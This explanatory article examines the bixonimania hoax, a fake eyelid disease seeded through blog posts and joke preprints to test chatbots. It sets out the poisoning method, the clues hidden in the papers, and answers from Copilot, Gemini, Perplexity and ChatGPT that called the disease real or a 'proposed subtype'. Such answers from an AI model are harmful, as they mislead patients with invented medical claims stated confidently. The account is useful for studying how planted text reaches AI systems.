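# Bixonimania, the invented eye disease that AI chatbots described as real

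## What is bixonimania, and who invented it?

Bixonimania is an eyelid disease that does not exist. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, made it up in 2024. She and her team put texts about it online to see whether AI chatbots would pass it on as medical fact. The chatbots did, and so did an article in a medical journal.

The first texts about bixonimania were blog posts on Medium in March 2024. By 13 April Microsoft's chatbot Copilot was describing it as a rare disease, according to the physician Milton Lum in The Star's *Bixonimania* (2026). Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT also treated the disease as real that April, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. Two mock research papers appeared on Preprints.org, a website for studies that no journal has yet reviewed,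 on 26 April and 6 May.

*Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, a study of dark circles around the eyes published in the journal Cureus in November 2024, cited the invented disease. Cureus retracted it on 30 March 2026 after an enquiry from the journal Nature, as Tangermann reports in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*. The hoax became widely known only after Nature published a news feature about it on 7 April. Two days later the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a body of mostly wealthy states, entered the case in its register of AI incidents as *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026). Preprints.org withdrew the second mock paper on 10 April, and the first is no longer online either. Osmanovic Thunström gave her account on 22 May 2026 in a Scientific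 American podcast interview, *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*.

### The invented disease and the real one

The first mock paper, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), describes a rare disorder that turns the eyelids pink, affects roughly one person in 90,000 and may come from exposure to blue light. The closest real condition is periorbital melanosis, a darkening of the skin around the eyes commonly called dark circles. *Beyond Aesthetics* reports that some studies have found it in up to 78% of the general population. *Periocular rejuvenation* explains that doctors use the term as a clinical description rather than for one disorder. It attributes brown or black colour to pigment, blue or pink colour to blood vessels under thin skin, and some cases to shadow alone, and it lists inherited traits, sunlight, inflammation and lack of sleep as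 possible contributors.

Bixonimania resembled a real condition, and a pink tint around the eye is a plausible symptom. The title of the second mock paper contains "periorbital hyperpigmentation", another name for periorbital melanosis, so authors writing about real dark circles had a conceivable reason to cite it. The rarity, the single suspected cause and the name were made up. Doctors use the ending "-mania" in psychiatry, and Lum considers it the giveaway for a medical reader.

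### Osmanovic Thunström's work before the hoax

Osmanovic Thunström, who was a child of Bosnia before she was a scientist in Sweden, works in several places at once.

She is a researcher at the University of Gothenburg and works at the Center for Digital Health at Sahlgrenska University Hospital, in the same city. She is also an AI strategist and innovation manager at Chalmers Industriteknik, a Swedish research and development organisation. She had not yet finished her doctorate when she planted the disease. The university's staff page listed her as a doctoral student in psychiatry and neurochemistry in July 2024, and she defended her thesis on 7 February 2025.

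The thesis, *Evaluating Virtual Reality and Artificial Intelligence as Emerging Digital Tools*, is about software for mental health care. In its first study, she and her co-authors reviewed 565 virtual reality games on commercial platforms. They excluded 383 for violence, horror, adult content or movement likely to cause nausea, and noted that the remaining 182 lacked clinical testing. Two further studies are about BETSY, a chatbot for mild to moderate anxiety that the team designed with patients, nurses, doctors and psychologists. In a randomised trial, 45 healthy volunteers used it either as plain text or as a talking digital figure. They rated its usability above average but found it somewhat limiting and repetitive.

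The fourth study is the most similar to the bixonimania case. The team examined how an AI therapist responded to people who talked about suicide. It could give helpful and safe support, but the testers also managed to "prompt-hack" it by wording their messages to draw out inappropriate recommendations. The misleading text in that study came from the user, whereas the text about bixonimania came from the web, and the user might not know it was there.

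She had also tested academic publishing before. In 2022 she gave GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that predates ChatGPT, a one-line instruction to write a 500-word academic thesis about itself, with references. The result impressed her, so she and her adviser, Steinn Steingrimsson, decided to try for a full paper. She says in Scientific American's *We Asked GPT-3 to Write an Academic Paper about Itself* that they prompted the model section by section, allowed it at most three attempts at each and did no editing. The paper took two hours. The journal's submission form required a surname for the first author, GPT-3, and she entered "None". It also required every author's consent, so she asked GPT-3 and got a yes. They posted the paper on HAL, a French server for unreviewed work, and in the summer of 2022 it was awaiting review at a journal.

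She wrote that she chose that subject partly because, if GPT-3 made mistakes about itself, the attempt to publish would not necessarily spread AI-generated misinformation. In 2024, however, she deliberately put false medical information about bixonimania online, although she says she first consulted physicians and patients to limit the harm.

### Why she did it

Osmanovic Thunström got the idea from her teaching. She lectured on where language models get their text, and she told Scientific American that few of her students, and few people even in AI, understood how developers build these systems. She wanted a case that "leaves breadcrumbs throughout the whole system", from a loose mention on a blog to a full-blown disease in a chatbot's answer. A disease was the obvious choice because most of her students were in medicine, psychology or other health fields.

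An invented word suits this purpose well. If she had planted a false claim about conjunctivitis, nobody could have told whether a chatbot's error came from her texts or from one of the many other pages on the subject. There was no literature on bixonimania before March 2024, so a chatbot that described it in the same terms as her texts had almost certainly drawn on them, directly or indirectly.

It was also a test, and she did not foresee the result. She thought the word might surface at some point because of the blogs, but doubted even that because she had made only a few mentions of it. She was convinced the mock papers would not get through, and expected to show her students that some kind of filter existed.

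She has since described a wider purpose. N1's *How a scientist of Bosnian origin tricked artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes her as saying that the experiment was not designed simply to mock AI, and that it reflects how people "have forgotten to be skeptical" when information comes so easily. She may have drawn part of this lesson afterwards, since by April 2026 she knew that human authors had cited the disease. But she had also filled the mock papers with jokes that she thought would "catch the human eye, at least", so she had human readers partly in mind from the start.

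### How a text on the web gets into a chatbot's answer

A chatbot is built on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Much of this training data comes from the open web. Osmanovic Thunström says most of the data behind commercial models comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that has collected web pages in a public archive since 2007. Companies use different mixes of sources and often do not publish them, so Common Crawl's exact share of any one chatbot's training data is hard to know.

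Roughly speaking, a program in training takes a passage and, at each point, assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that could come next. If it gave the true next piece a probability *p*, the penalty is −log *p*. With natural logarithms, the penalty is close to 0 when *p* is close to 1, about 2.3 when *p* is 0.1, and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. The program adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, slightly to reduce the penalty, then moves on to the next passage. After an enormous number of these steps, the weights hold a great deal of grammar, style and fact.

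Training penalizes a model for failing to predict the next word, whether or not the text is true. The model incurs the same kind of penalty on "bixonimania is a rare disorder of the eyelids" as on a sentence about glaucoma. Developers therefore have to guard against false text in other ways. They filter and weight their sources beforehand, and afterwards they train the model further on examples and human ratings of good answers. Osmanovic Thunström acknowledges that people sift the data, but says they cannot always catch a false text, especially one that looks credible.

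A model's training data ends at a cut-off date, so it doesn't include a blog post written later. After the company releases the model, its weights don't change until the company retrains or replaces it.

Many chatbots get around this limit with live search, also called retrieval. When someone asks such a chatbot what bixonimania is, the software queries a search engine, fetches some of the resulting pages, and adds extracts from them to the model's input alongside the question. The model then writes its answer from this input, and its weights do not change. The extracts for an ordinary disease would come from hospitals, textbooks and health agencies, but those for a word coined last month may come only from pages by the person who coined it, with no other source to contradict them.

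The two routes differ in speed and in how long a falsehood lasts. Live search can bring a page into an answer within days or even hours after it is published, but not once the page is gone from the web and the search index. Training takes months, but a model keeps what it absorbed from a page even if the author deletes the original. In the interview, Osmanovic Thunström emphasizes training and Common Crawl, though she also mentions that today's systems take in "real-time information" from the internet.

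A hallucination usually means a false statement that a model makes up and presents as fact. Neither route quite fits that meaning, because a human made up bixonimania. When the search chatbot Perplexity gave the disease's prevalence as one in 90,000, it was repeating the figure in the first mock paper. Security researchers have a separate term, data poisoning, for placing false or harmful text where a model will learn from it or retrieve it.

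### What a preprint is, and what peer review adds

A preprint is a complete research paper that its authors share publicly before a journal has had it peer reviewed. Preprints let researchers share work quickly, and anyone can read them for free. Columbia University's library notes that physicists and mathematicians have long accepted the practice, while medicine has only recently begun to accept it. Preprint servers screen submissions, typically for offensive or non-scientific material and for anything that might endanger health or biosecurity, but this screening is far less rigorous than peer review.

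The first mock paper was credited to Izgubljenovic and colleagues, who are invented. According to the server's record, Preprints.org received it on 15 April 2024, approved it on 25 April and put it online the next morning, although its results section includes the words "this entire paper is made up". Osmanovic Thunström calls preprints academia's "tabloids" because anything can end up there.

Journals add a check called peer review. An editor sends the manuscript to researchers in the field, who criticise its methods, reasoning and conclusions in detail. The editor then accepts it, rejects it or asks for changes. Reviewers seldom see the raw data or open every reference, so a paper can pass with a bad reference, as the Cureus article did.

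The distinction is easy to lose once a preprint is online. The mock papers were labeled "not peer-reviewed" at the top. But Seton Hall University's *Preprints, Postprints & ePrints* points out that a preprint, like a journal article, gets a DOI, a permanent identifier that makes it easy to cite. The label doesn't appear in someone else's list of references, where the entry looks much like any other.

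Journals and preprint servers also correct the record differently. A journal issues a retraction, a formal notice that readers should not rely on an article. In the *Retraction* of the article by Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2026), the editor-in-chief of Cureus gave as the reason three irrelevant references, one of them to "a fictitious disease"; the authors disagreed with the decision. A preprint server can withdraw a paper and leave a notice in its place. Preprints.org did this with the second mock paper, *Bixonimania: Exploring the Influence of Blue Light* (2024), because its content was fabricated. By then the paper had been online for 23 months.

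## What did the planted texts say, and how plain were the signs that they were invented?

Osmanovic Thunström planted two blog posts and the two mock papers, and designed all four to look trustworthy to a machine. She told Scientific American that she invented a university because universities rank highly as sources of information, and a researcher because people count for more than companies, especially people at a credible institution. She used the word on blogs so that it would appear in several places. She also put signs throughout the papers that none of it was real.

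One paper, called "the detector paper" here, presents a program that detects the disease. The other, "the trial paper", presents a clinical trial. The signs of invention are much less plain in the trial paper than in the detector paper, though retellings of the hoax tend to mix the clues from both.

### The Medium posts and the name

The account gptmanuscript published the posts in March 2024. One, dated 16 March, was titled "How many people suffer from Bixonimania?" According to the newsletter AI Central's *Bixonimania* (2026), the posts presented the disease as a form of periorbital melanosis (dark circles around the eyes) caused by blue light. That description is secondhand, and AI Central wrongly places the mock papers on SciProfiles, an academic social network, instead of Preprints.org. If the newsletter is right about the posts, they tied the disease to real dark circles more directly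 than the papers did, since neither paper uses the phrase "periorbital melanosis".

The detector paper also cites a Medium post. The ninth item in its reference list is listed as a page of frequently asked questions from "The Bixonimania Research Foundation", but the link leads to the gptmanuscript account, at an address that refers to a conference and a new study. The team marked the entry "(Fictional Reference)". A reader who only skimmed the list could still have thought that the disease had its own foundation.

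The clues Osmanovic Thunström lists in Scientific American all come from the papers. The signs in the posts were the name of the disease and perhaps the "gpt" in the account name.

She chose an absurd name as a safeguard against deceiving anyone, according to the American Council on Science and Health's *Should you trust an AI doctor?* (2026). The name is the one clue that appears wherever the disease is mentioned, including the blog posts, the abstracts, other people's reference lists and the chatbots' answers. But its psychiatric ending is only a weak sign that the disease was invented. Dermatologists regularly see patients with trichotillomania, a compulsion to pull out hair that can include the eyelashes, so a "-mania" around the eye would not be new to them. And a patient who has never thought about medical suffixes has no reason to find bixonimania stranger than blepharitis, a real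 inflammation of the eyelids.

### The detector paper

*Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* describes a program that decides from pictures of eyelids whether a person has the disease. Its invented authors report that they gathered millions of images of people exposed to blue light, cropped them to the eyelid, and used them to train a convolutional neural network, a kind of program that learns to recognise visual patterns from labelled examples. They say it was right 92% of the time on images they had held back for testing.

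The method is ordinary, and real teams have built skin cancer detectors in much the same way. The reference list includes a real classic of the field, a 1998 paper on document recognition by Yann LeCun and colleagues, so a reader who checked only that entry would have found nothing wrong.

The figures look respectable too, until someone combines them. The paper gives a sensitivity of 0.94, which is the share of sick people that the program catches, and a specificity of 0.90, the share of healthy people that it correctly clears. If a fraction *q* of the test images show the disease, then

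accuracy = 0.94*q* + 0.90(1 − *q*)

and an accuracy of 0.92 requires *q* to be 0.5. Half the test images must therefore have come from patients. But the abstract puts the disease at one person in 90,000, which means that a million people picked at random would include about eleven patients. The authors do not explain where they found the rest. In the discussion they also credit themselves with succeeding on "limited training data", having earlier claimed millions of images.

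The detector would also be useless for screening. Among 90,000 people, it would probably find the one patient but also flag about 9,000 healthy people. Real studies of rare diseases have the same problem, so a reader could notice it and still think the paper was genuine.

The figure of one in 90,000, which Perplexity repeated, appears once, in the abstract. The body of the paper doesn't support it or explain how it was reached.

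The discussion section comes closer to medical advice. It says that doctors often confuse bixonimania with conjunctivitis if they don't ask about blue light, and that most patients lose their symptoms after two weeks of wearing glasses that filter it. These are the most practical claims in either paper, and they appear a few lines below an admission that the condition is "very rare, and made up".

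The server lists the paper under computer science, in the subject of artificial intelligence and machine learning, although the paper reports on a disease and its treatment. This may have affected the screening, because someone checking a computer science submission might look at the algorithm without assessing the claims about eyelids.

### The trial paper

The team submitted *Bixonimania: Exploring the Influence of Blue Light* on Saturday 4 May 2024, and Preprints.org had it online by Monday. It is supposed to be a randomised controlled trial, in which chance decides who gets the treatment. The treatment was a lamp, which the exposure group kept on at home for up to twelve hours a day for four weeks. The control group avoided screens where they could.

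By the end of the trial, the exposure group's eyelids had become 15% more pigmented on average, compared with less than 2% for the controls. The invented authors measured this with instruments that record colour, and also had two ophthalmologists, a dermatologist and an image-analysis program assess the eyelids. The participants rated their own eyelids every day. The conclusion is that blue light causes bixonimania, a stronger claim than the "potential link" in the detector paper. The trial paper also has a more authoritative form, because a randomised trial generally counts as better evidence in medicine than a study that only looks for a pattern.

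A careful reader could find contradictions in the trial even without doubting the disease. The abstract describes fifty participants divided between two groups, but the table of baseline characteristics lists fifty in each. The paper also describes recruiting people specifically for the exposure group and finding controls to match them, yet claims that everyone was assigned at random.

The self-ratings are worse. The scale ran from 1 (no pigmentation) to 10 (a very visible pink hue). The trial excluded anyone with an existing condition affecting the colour of the skin around the eyes, yet the exposure group started with an average of 7. The results section reports that this average rose by 3 points, which would require every participant in the group to give a rating of 10. The control group started with an average of 4, and random assignment would very rarely produce a gap that large between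 two groups of fifty.

It is hard to know how many of these faults the team put in on purpose. Some look like jokes, such as the rule that excludes people with "known allergies to blue light exposure", or the picture captioned as stage 4 of a disease for which nobody has described stages 1 to 3. Others may just be careless mistakes, since the team wasn't trying to write a good paper. Either way, sloppy numbers also appear in real papers, so a reader who finds them is more likely to conclude that the study is bad than that the disease doesn't exist.

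### What a reader needed to know to catch the clues

Any reader could recognize some of the clues without special knowledge, but would need to have studied dermatology to catch the others. The table shows where each clue appears in the two papers.

| Clue | What it takes to catch it | Detector paper | Trial paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Made up", "fictional" | Reading the sentence | Data collection, results, discussion, conclusions, references | Study design, intervention, results |
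| "r-BS design" | English slang | Absent | Title |
| Lead author's name | Bosnian or a closely related language | Author details | Author details |
| Non-existent university | A web search | Data collection, funding, acknowledgments | Funding, acknowledgments |
| Characters and places from fiction | Popular culture | Funding, acknowledgments | Funding, acknowledgments |
| "Blue" light of 500–700 nm | School physics | Abstract, data collection | Abstract, introduction, intervention |
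| Skin types Q and Z | Dermatology | Absent | Abstract, results, discussion |
| Earlier studies of bixonimania | Looking up the references | Discussion, references | References |

The detector paper contains six open admissions that its material is made up, counting the label on the ninth reference. The results section calls the program's accuracy "of course an impressive feat as this entire paper is made up", and the conclusions refer to the disease's "fictional nature".

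The trial paper has three signs that it was invented, all in references to the participants. It describes recruiting "fifty made-up individuals", telling "the very made-up participants" to leave the lamp on, and comparing the made-up individuals by skin type. It never states that the disease or the study is invented. Because the paper is about eyelid colour, a reader in a hurry could take "made-up" to mean wearing makeup.

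Osmanovic Thunström remembers the warnings as stronger than they were. She told Scientific American that the methods section contains statements that the entire paper is made up and that fifty made-up individuals went through the procedure. She thinks this and the title should be enough to make anyone stop reading. But the two statements are in different papers, and the plainest warning, that the entire paper is made up, is in the results section. The trial paper has the "BS" title but not that warning, so nobody who read only one of the papers could have seen both.

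The warnings also appear in the same sentences as ordinary scientific prose. For instance, the sentence that calls the disease made up goes on to explain why there are so few studies to compare the results with. Someone collecting facts about bixonimania can take the scientific part of such a sentence and leave out the warning.

The funding statements contain jokes. The listed funders are the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, "for its work in advanced trickery", and the University of Fellowship of the Ring and the Galactic Triad. Sideshow Bob is a villain in *The Simpsons*. The grant number, 99942, is also the catalogue number of Apophis, an asteroid that astronomers once feared might hit the Earth. In the trial paper, the grant number is 99942-666.

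In the detector paper's acknowledgments, the authors thank Ross Geller, the palaeontologist from *Friends*, and Professor Maria Bohm of Starfleet Academy for the use of "her lab onboard the USS Enterprise". Press coverage made the *Star Trek* reference famous, though the American Council on Science and Health renders it as "the Stellar Academy". The reference does not appear in the trial paper, whose authors thank Dinesh Chugtai and Bertram Gilfoyle, two programmers in the television comedy *Silicon Valley*, for "their excellent work in audience stimulation". Those names pass easily for those of real colleagues.

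Almost anyone who reached the funding statement of either paper would have known that something was wrong. But the statement comes just before the acknowledgments and references, in a part that many readers skip.

The lead author is Lazljiv Izgubljenovic. *Lažljiv* is Bosnian for "lying", *izgubljen* means "lost", and "-ović" is a common surname ending. Osmanovic Thunström says that Google Translate renders the full name as "the Lying Loser". Some 15 to 20 million speakers of Bosnian, Croatian, Serbian and Montenegrin could understand the joke, but few other people would. The citation that Preprints.org supplies also omits the word for "lying", because it shortens the name to "Izgubljenovic, L." N1 reports that the author's photograph was AI-generated.

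A co-author, Betsy Thurberg, shares her first name with BETSY, the chatbot from Osmanovic Thunström's thesis. The trial paper gives an N. Skanesson equal credit for the research and writing, but the server's author list includes no one by that name.

Asteria Horizon University in Nova City, California, does not exist, and neither does the city. Osmanovic Thunström concedes that a reader could miss this clue, since there are so many universities. The detector paper spells the name "Austeria" once and "Asteria" twice.

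Both papers give an absurd definition of blue light, as light with a wavelength of 500 to 700 nanometres. Textbooks commonly put blue at roughly 400 to 500. The papers' range starts about where blue ends and runs through green, yellow and orange to red. The detector paper's treatment is glasses that filter blue light, but these would let most of that range through, so they could hardly cure a disease that it caused.

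The skin types are a joke for dermatologists, who use the Fitzpatrick scale to grade skin from type I to type VI by how readily it burns and tans. The trial paper's abstract lists types Q and Z, and its table adds a group that runs backwards from G to B. A specialist would see the mistake at once, but most other people would assume the types were real.

Both papers cite earlier research on bixonimania, including a 2022 article by "Wright" on circadian rhythms and two from 2023 on how the disease develops and how to manage it. Osmanovic Thunström did not publish the word until March 2024, but nobody outside her circle knew that in 2024, so readers could not tell from the dates alone that the articles were invented. They had to search for the articles to discover that they did not exist. The detector paper also cites the eighth issue of the *British Journal of Ophthalmology* for 2024, but Preprints.org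 posted the paper in April, months before the monthly journal's eighth issue was due.

### What the abstracts leave out

Neither abstract contains the words "made up", "fictional" or anything like them. The detector paper's abstract describes a rare disease and gives a suspected cause, a prevalence and an accuracy figure. Its only clue besides the name is the wavelength of the light. The trial paper's abstract has the wavelength and the skin types as clues, and its title has "r-BS". That could pass for a trial design, because real designs also have opaque abbreviations and it comes straight after "RCT", which is genuine.

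Readers who saw only the abstracts needed some knowledge of physics or dermatology to suspect anything, but any attentive reader who finished the detector paper had reason to be suspicious. The abstracts matter because literature databases reproduce them, search engines show pieces of them, and busy researchers often use them to decide whether a paper is worth citing. The detector paper's record page showed the title, authors, abstract, two keywords and a ready-made citation, none of which contained a warning.

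Software that fetches only part of a document could also miss the warnings. The full text includes them, but they are only a few phrases in well over a thousand words that otherwise describe bixonimania as a disease.

This makes the hoax a somewhat different test from the one its best-known jokes suggest. Only a reader who reached the acknowledgments would have seen the reference to Starfleet Academy. It is fair to expect that of people who cite papers, since they are supposed to have read them, and of the server's screeners, who had the detector paper for ten days. But someone who asked a chatbot about sore eyes never saw the papers.

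### The withdrawal

On 9 April 2026, two days after Nature's feature, *Fake Diseases and Fake Papers* (Reuther, 2026) still described whether to leave the papers up as an ethical question for the authors. Preprints.org withdrew the trial paper the next day, citing in its notice "fabricated and non-authentic content that does not represent valid scientific research".

The notice does not name anyone who requested the withdrawal. Smithsonian magazine attributes the removal of both papers to the server, which fits the notice's wording, as it reads like an editor's verdict on a submission. Osmanovic Thunström may have agreed to the withdrawal or even requested it, but there is no good evidence that the decision was hers. The timing suggests that the publicity prompted it, since the content had been openly absurd from the day the server approved it.

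The withdrawal notice doesn't mention an experiment or state that bixonimania does not exist. Someone who follows an old citation to the page learns that one study of the disease was fabricated, and could reasonably assume that better ones exist. The page still shows the title, with "Withdrawn" in front of it, and the names of Lazljiv Izgubljenovic and two of his colleagues.

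## What did the chatbots tell people?

Four chatbots described bixonimania as a real disease in April 2024, and ChatGPT did so again in March 2026, days after calling it probably made up. The table gives the answers reported by Smithsonian magazine, The Star, Tangermann and da Costa, in *AI Chatbots Confidently Diagnosed a Disease That Doesn’t Exist*. Most of these answers come from Nature's feature, so repetition by several outlets doesn't make an answer better established.

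| When | Chatbot | Answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 April 2024 | Copilot | "Bixonimania is indeed an intriguing and relatively rare condition" | Smithsonian magazine; date from The Star |
| April 2024 | Gemini | Too much blue light causes it; see an ophthalmologist | Smithsonian magazine, The Star |
| 27 April 2024 | Perplexity | It affects one person in 90,000 | The Star |
| April 2024 | ChatGPT | Whether a user's symptoms might mean bixonimania | Smithsonian magazine |
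| 11 March 2026 | ChatGPT | "Probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label" | Tangermann; date from da Costa |
| A few days later | ChatGPT | The disease is real | Tangermann |
| 2026 | ChatGPT | A "proposed subtype" | da Costa |
| 2026 | Copilot | "Not widely recognized" | da Costa |

### The first answers

Copilot's answer came four weeks after the Medium post dated 16 March and two days before Preprints.org received the first mock paper. Copilot therefore could not have seen the mock papers' mention of Starfleet Academy or the sentence "this entire paper is made up". This first answer can only have come from the blog posts, some other early mention of the word, or the question itself. Tangermann instead writes that the chatbots took up the disease within weeks of the team uploading the papers, and other retellings also put the papers first.

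Perplexity gave its figure of one in 90,000 the day after the first mock paper went online. Nurse.org's *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports instead that Perplexity told one user that 90,000 people worldwide had the disorder. This looks like a misreading of the rate, but the two figures happen to agree, because one in 90,000 of the world's roughly 8.1 billion people in 2024 is 90,000. Either the chatbot or the website could have produced the second figure from the first.

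None of these accounts quotes ChatGPT's 2024 answers, and they describe them differently. According to the Argentine newspaper La Nación (2026), ChatGPT helped users work out whether they had bixonimania or something else. da Costa writes that it diagnosed the disease in people who had asked only about their eyelids. In La Nación's version, the user may have brought up the disease, and ChatGPT failed to correct them. da Costa's version is considerably worse, because ChatGPT introduced the disease to people who had never heard of it.

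### Asking about the disease and asking about symptoms

Smithsonian magazine reports that some answers came from questions that named bixonimania and others from questions about excess colour in the eyelids due to blue light, but it does not specify which question prompted each answer. Copilot's "indeed" reads like a reply to someone who had already used the name.

In April 2024 hardly anyone outside the team knew the word "bixonimania", so few others would have asked a chatbot about it. The answers to "What is bixonimania?" therefore show little about what patients were hearing at the time. They do show whether a chatbot would detect that a supposed disease had almost no literature behind it, and all four did badly, judging by the reported answers. Their performance became more relevant once a journal article had cited the disease, because readers of the article might well have looked it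 up.

A question about eyelid colour is closer to what a patient would ask. But if it also mentions blue light, it includes the cause invented for bixonimania and nearly defines the disease without naming it. Few real diseases would fit that description as well.

The hardest test would be to give a chatbot only symptoms, such as sore eyes and pink eyelids, without mentioning a cause. Osmanovic Thunström started with something like this, and bixonimania was not the first suggestion.

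### How the disease came up in conversation

She described the conversation to Scientific American, acting out both parts. She told the chatbot that she had red or pink eyelids and asked what they could be. It listed and ranked conjunctivitis, allergies and other possibilities. She rejected these, explaining for instance that she was not in pain. When the chatbot asked whether she had been spending time in front of a screen, she said she had spent a lot, and that she had been thinking about getting blue-light glasses. The chatbot then discussed blue light and suggested several more conditions, including hyperpigmentation and, eventually, bixonimania.

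"So it wasn't, thankfully, the first thing it suggested," she said. The disease came up once the chatbot had ruled out everything else.

Doctors also turn to rare diseases when the common ones no longer fit. But a doctor would look at the eyelid, while the chatbot had only her description. Eczema and blepharitis can both redden the eyelids, and a patient could easily describe either one badly. Anyone who reached the end of such a conversation would first have rejected several likely explanations. Most people with conjunctivitis would presumably have stopped when the chatbot suggested it.

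Osmanovic Thunström also knew which diagnosis the conversation was meant to reach. By then she had mentioned pink eyelids, long hours at a screen and blue-light glasses, which are the main symptom, the supposed cause and the cure in the detector paper. A real patient could have mentioned all three unprompted, since plenty of people with tired eyes blame their screens, but nobody has measured how many would. She doesn't name the chatbot, and her only indication of the date is that she was checking symptoms this way "in the beginning".

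### The answers of 2026

In March 2026, Nature asked ChatGPT about bixonimania, and the chatbot replied that it was probably "a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label". When Nature asked again a few days later, ChatGPT described the disease as real.

OpenAI need not have changed anything in between. A chatbot usually picks each next word partly at random, using the probabilities that the model assigns, so the same question can get different answers. Suppose ChatGPT treated bixonimania as real in a fraction *p* of its answers. Two separate questions would then get opposite answers with probability

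2*p*(1 − *p*)

This is 50% if *p* is 0.5, and still 18% if *p* is 0.9. So Nature's two answers could have come from a chatbot that was nearly always wrong or one that was nearly always right. Different wording, or a live search on only one occasion, could also explain the change.

ChatGPT gave the better answer 19 days before Cureus retracted the article that cited the disease and almost four weeks before Nature's feature appeared, so news coverage cannot explain it. Both mock papers had been public for nearly two years by then, and ChatGPT may have drawn on the warnings in them. It may also have drawn on the disease's odd name or the lack of any other research.

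The two hedged answers in the table are harder to judge. "Not widely recognized" is literally true of a disease that does not exist, but a patient would probably take it to mean that a few doctors do recognise it. "Proposed subtype" sounds like ordinary scientific debate. A worried person would not have learned from either phrase that the disease does not exist.

Rachel Feltman of Scientific American introduced the podcast by telling listeners that several chatbots might have named bixonimania if asked "last year", meaning 2025. Smithsonian magazine makes the same point about ChatGPT. This is quite likely, given the answers chatbots gave before and after 2025, but neither outlet gives an example from that year.

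### What the companies replied

An OpenAI spokesperson told Nature that the technology had become "better at providing safe, accurate medical information", Tangermann reports. That may be true of medical questions in general, but Nature received its two contradictory answers only the month before the feature came out, so they came from the improved technology.

OpenAI had been more specific in January 2026. In a report described in Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026), it said its GPT-5 models were more likely to ask follow-up questions, look up the latest research online, hedge their answers and direct people to a professional when needed. These sensible habits would not necessarily have stopped chatbots from presenting bixonimania as real. In Osmanovic Thunström's example, a follow-up question steered the conversation towards screens. Looking up the latest research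 helps only when the research is real. Calling bixonimania a "proposed subtype" was already a hedge, and Gemini was already directing people to a professional in 2024.

Tangermann, da Costa, Smithsonian magazine and The Star report no reply from Google, Microsoft or Perplexity.

They also report no new tests after Nature's feature. On 20 September 2026 the Slovak broadcaster ta3, in *AI naletela na vymyslenú chorobu a rozdávala zdravotné rady* (2026), wrote that the chatbots had presented the disease as real "for a certain time". This suggests that the chatbots have stopped, but ta3 gives no recent answers as evidence.

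Bixonimania now has its own Wikipedia page and months of press coverage, so a chatbot with live search can find out that it was a hoax. If the test were repeated today, a correct answer would not show that the chatbot could recognise an invented disease before anyone had exposed it.

### How many people received the false diagnosis

In May 2026 the story reached a much larger audience through a post on X. According to the post, ChatGPT "diagnosed 40 million people" with bixonimania and told patients to see a specialist. *ChatGPT diagnoses fake disease, similar to M2C* (2026), an entry on a blog about the geography of the Book of Mormon, reproduces the post in full.

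The second claim seems to be a mix-up, because the post's author later attributes the advice to Gemini, as The Star does. The advice was probably the safest part of Gemini's answer, because an ophthalmologist would examine the eyelids and might find the real cause. The patient could still have spent money and waited anxiously for weeks for an appointment about a disease that doesn't exist.

The first claim is false. AI Central traced the number to an OpenAI estimate, reported by Axios in January, that more than 40 million people worldwide use ChatGPT for health information every day. The estimate has no specific connection to bixonimania, and it includes people trying to understand a medical bill or compare insurance plans. Axios had already corrected its story, which at first described all 40 million as Americans.

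AI Productivity's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease. ChatGPT Said It Was Real* also scales the finding up to ChatGPT's user base and projects that roughly 40 million people could have received false information. The projection would hold only if an enormous number of people had asked about the disease.

Nurse.org's headline has a smaller number, with ChatGPT diagnosing the disease "to Thousands", but the article gives no count of users who received the diagnosis.

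Thousands of people could plausibly have received the diagnosis. If one in a million of those 40 million daily users had received it, that would be 40 people a day, or more than 14,000 a year. At one in a billion, it would be about 15 a year. Nobody outside OpenAI could say which rate is closer, and OpenAI has not published a figure. The only people known to have received these answers are the researchers and journalists who deliberately sought them.

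"Diagnosed" is also a strong word for what happened. Milton Lum notes in The Star that a chatbot does not diagnose in the clinical sense, but that its replies looked enough like a diagnosis to cause harm.

The OECD's register nevertheless treats the harm as having happened. It classes the case as an "incident" rather than a "hazard", its term for an event that could plausibly lead to harm. AI software wrote the entry's explanation, and a notice on the page warns readers not to take it for the OECD's official view. According to the explanation, false information "can harm" people by "potentially" causing anxiety or unsuitable health decisions, which is an argument for calling the case a hazard. The entry lists "consumers" as the people affected and "other" as the type of harm, but it doesn't identify anyone who was harmed.

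### How good the evidence is

Osmanovic Thunström's team does not appear to have published a protocol, a count of trials or a paper on the chatbots' answers. Searches for the disease's name on PubMed, the main index of medical research, and on the preprint server arXiv return nothing by the team.

Lenz, a fact-checking website that runs on AI, cites a paper about the experiment that is very probably a hallucination. The paper supposedly appeared on arXiv in August 2024 and described using OpenAI's GPT-4o model to write fake studies for arXiv and for medRxiv, a server for medical preprints. No such paper is on arXiv, and the experiment's mock papers were actually on Preprints.org. Lenz also credits the experiment to researchers "including Alex Taylor", a name that appears in no other account of it. Lenz relied on the paper to rate the story of the invented disease "mostly true". The rating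 is correct, but one of Lenz's AI reviewers warned that the paper might be fabricated.

The evidence consists of answers that the team collected in 2024, answers that Nature obtained in 2026, and Osmanovic Thunström's recollections. Neither her interview nor the press accounts explain how the team saved the 2024 answers. They also leave out the exact questions, the version of each model, whether live search was switched on, and whether each question opened a new conversation. The last detail matters because a model's input includes the conversation so far, so a user who has mentioned bixonimania once is much more likely to see it again.

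A single answer is weak evidence of how often a chatbot makes the mistake, because we also need to know how many attempts failed to produce it. If a chatbot mentioned the disease in only 5% of its answers, someone who asked 20 times would still have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of seeing it at least once. Controlled tests with other invented medical terms are much better evidence of the error rate.

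One genuine example is enough to show that a chatbot can describe an invented disease as real, and there are examples from four companies' products. Nature's queries are useful because its journalists were outside the team behind the hoax and had no stake in its success, although a wrong answer did give them a better story.

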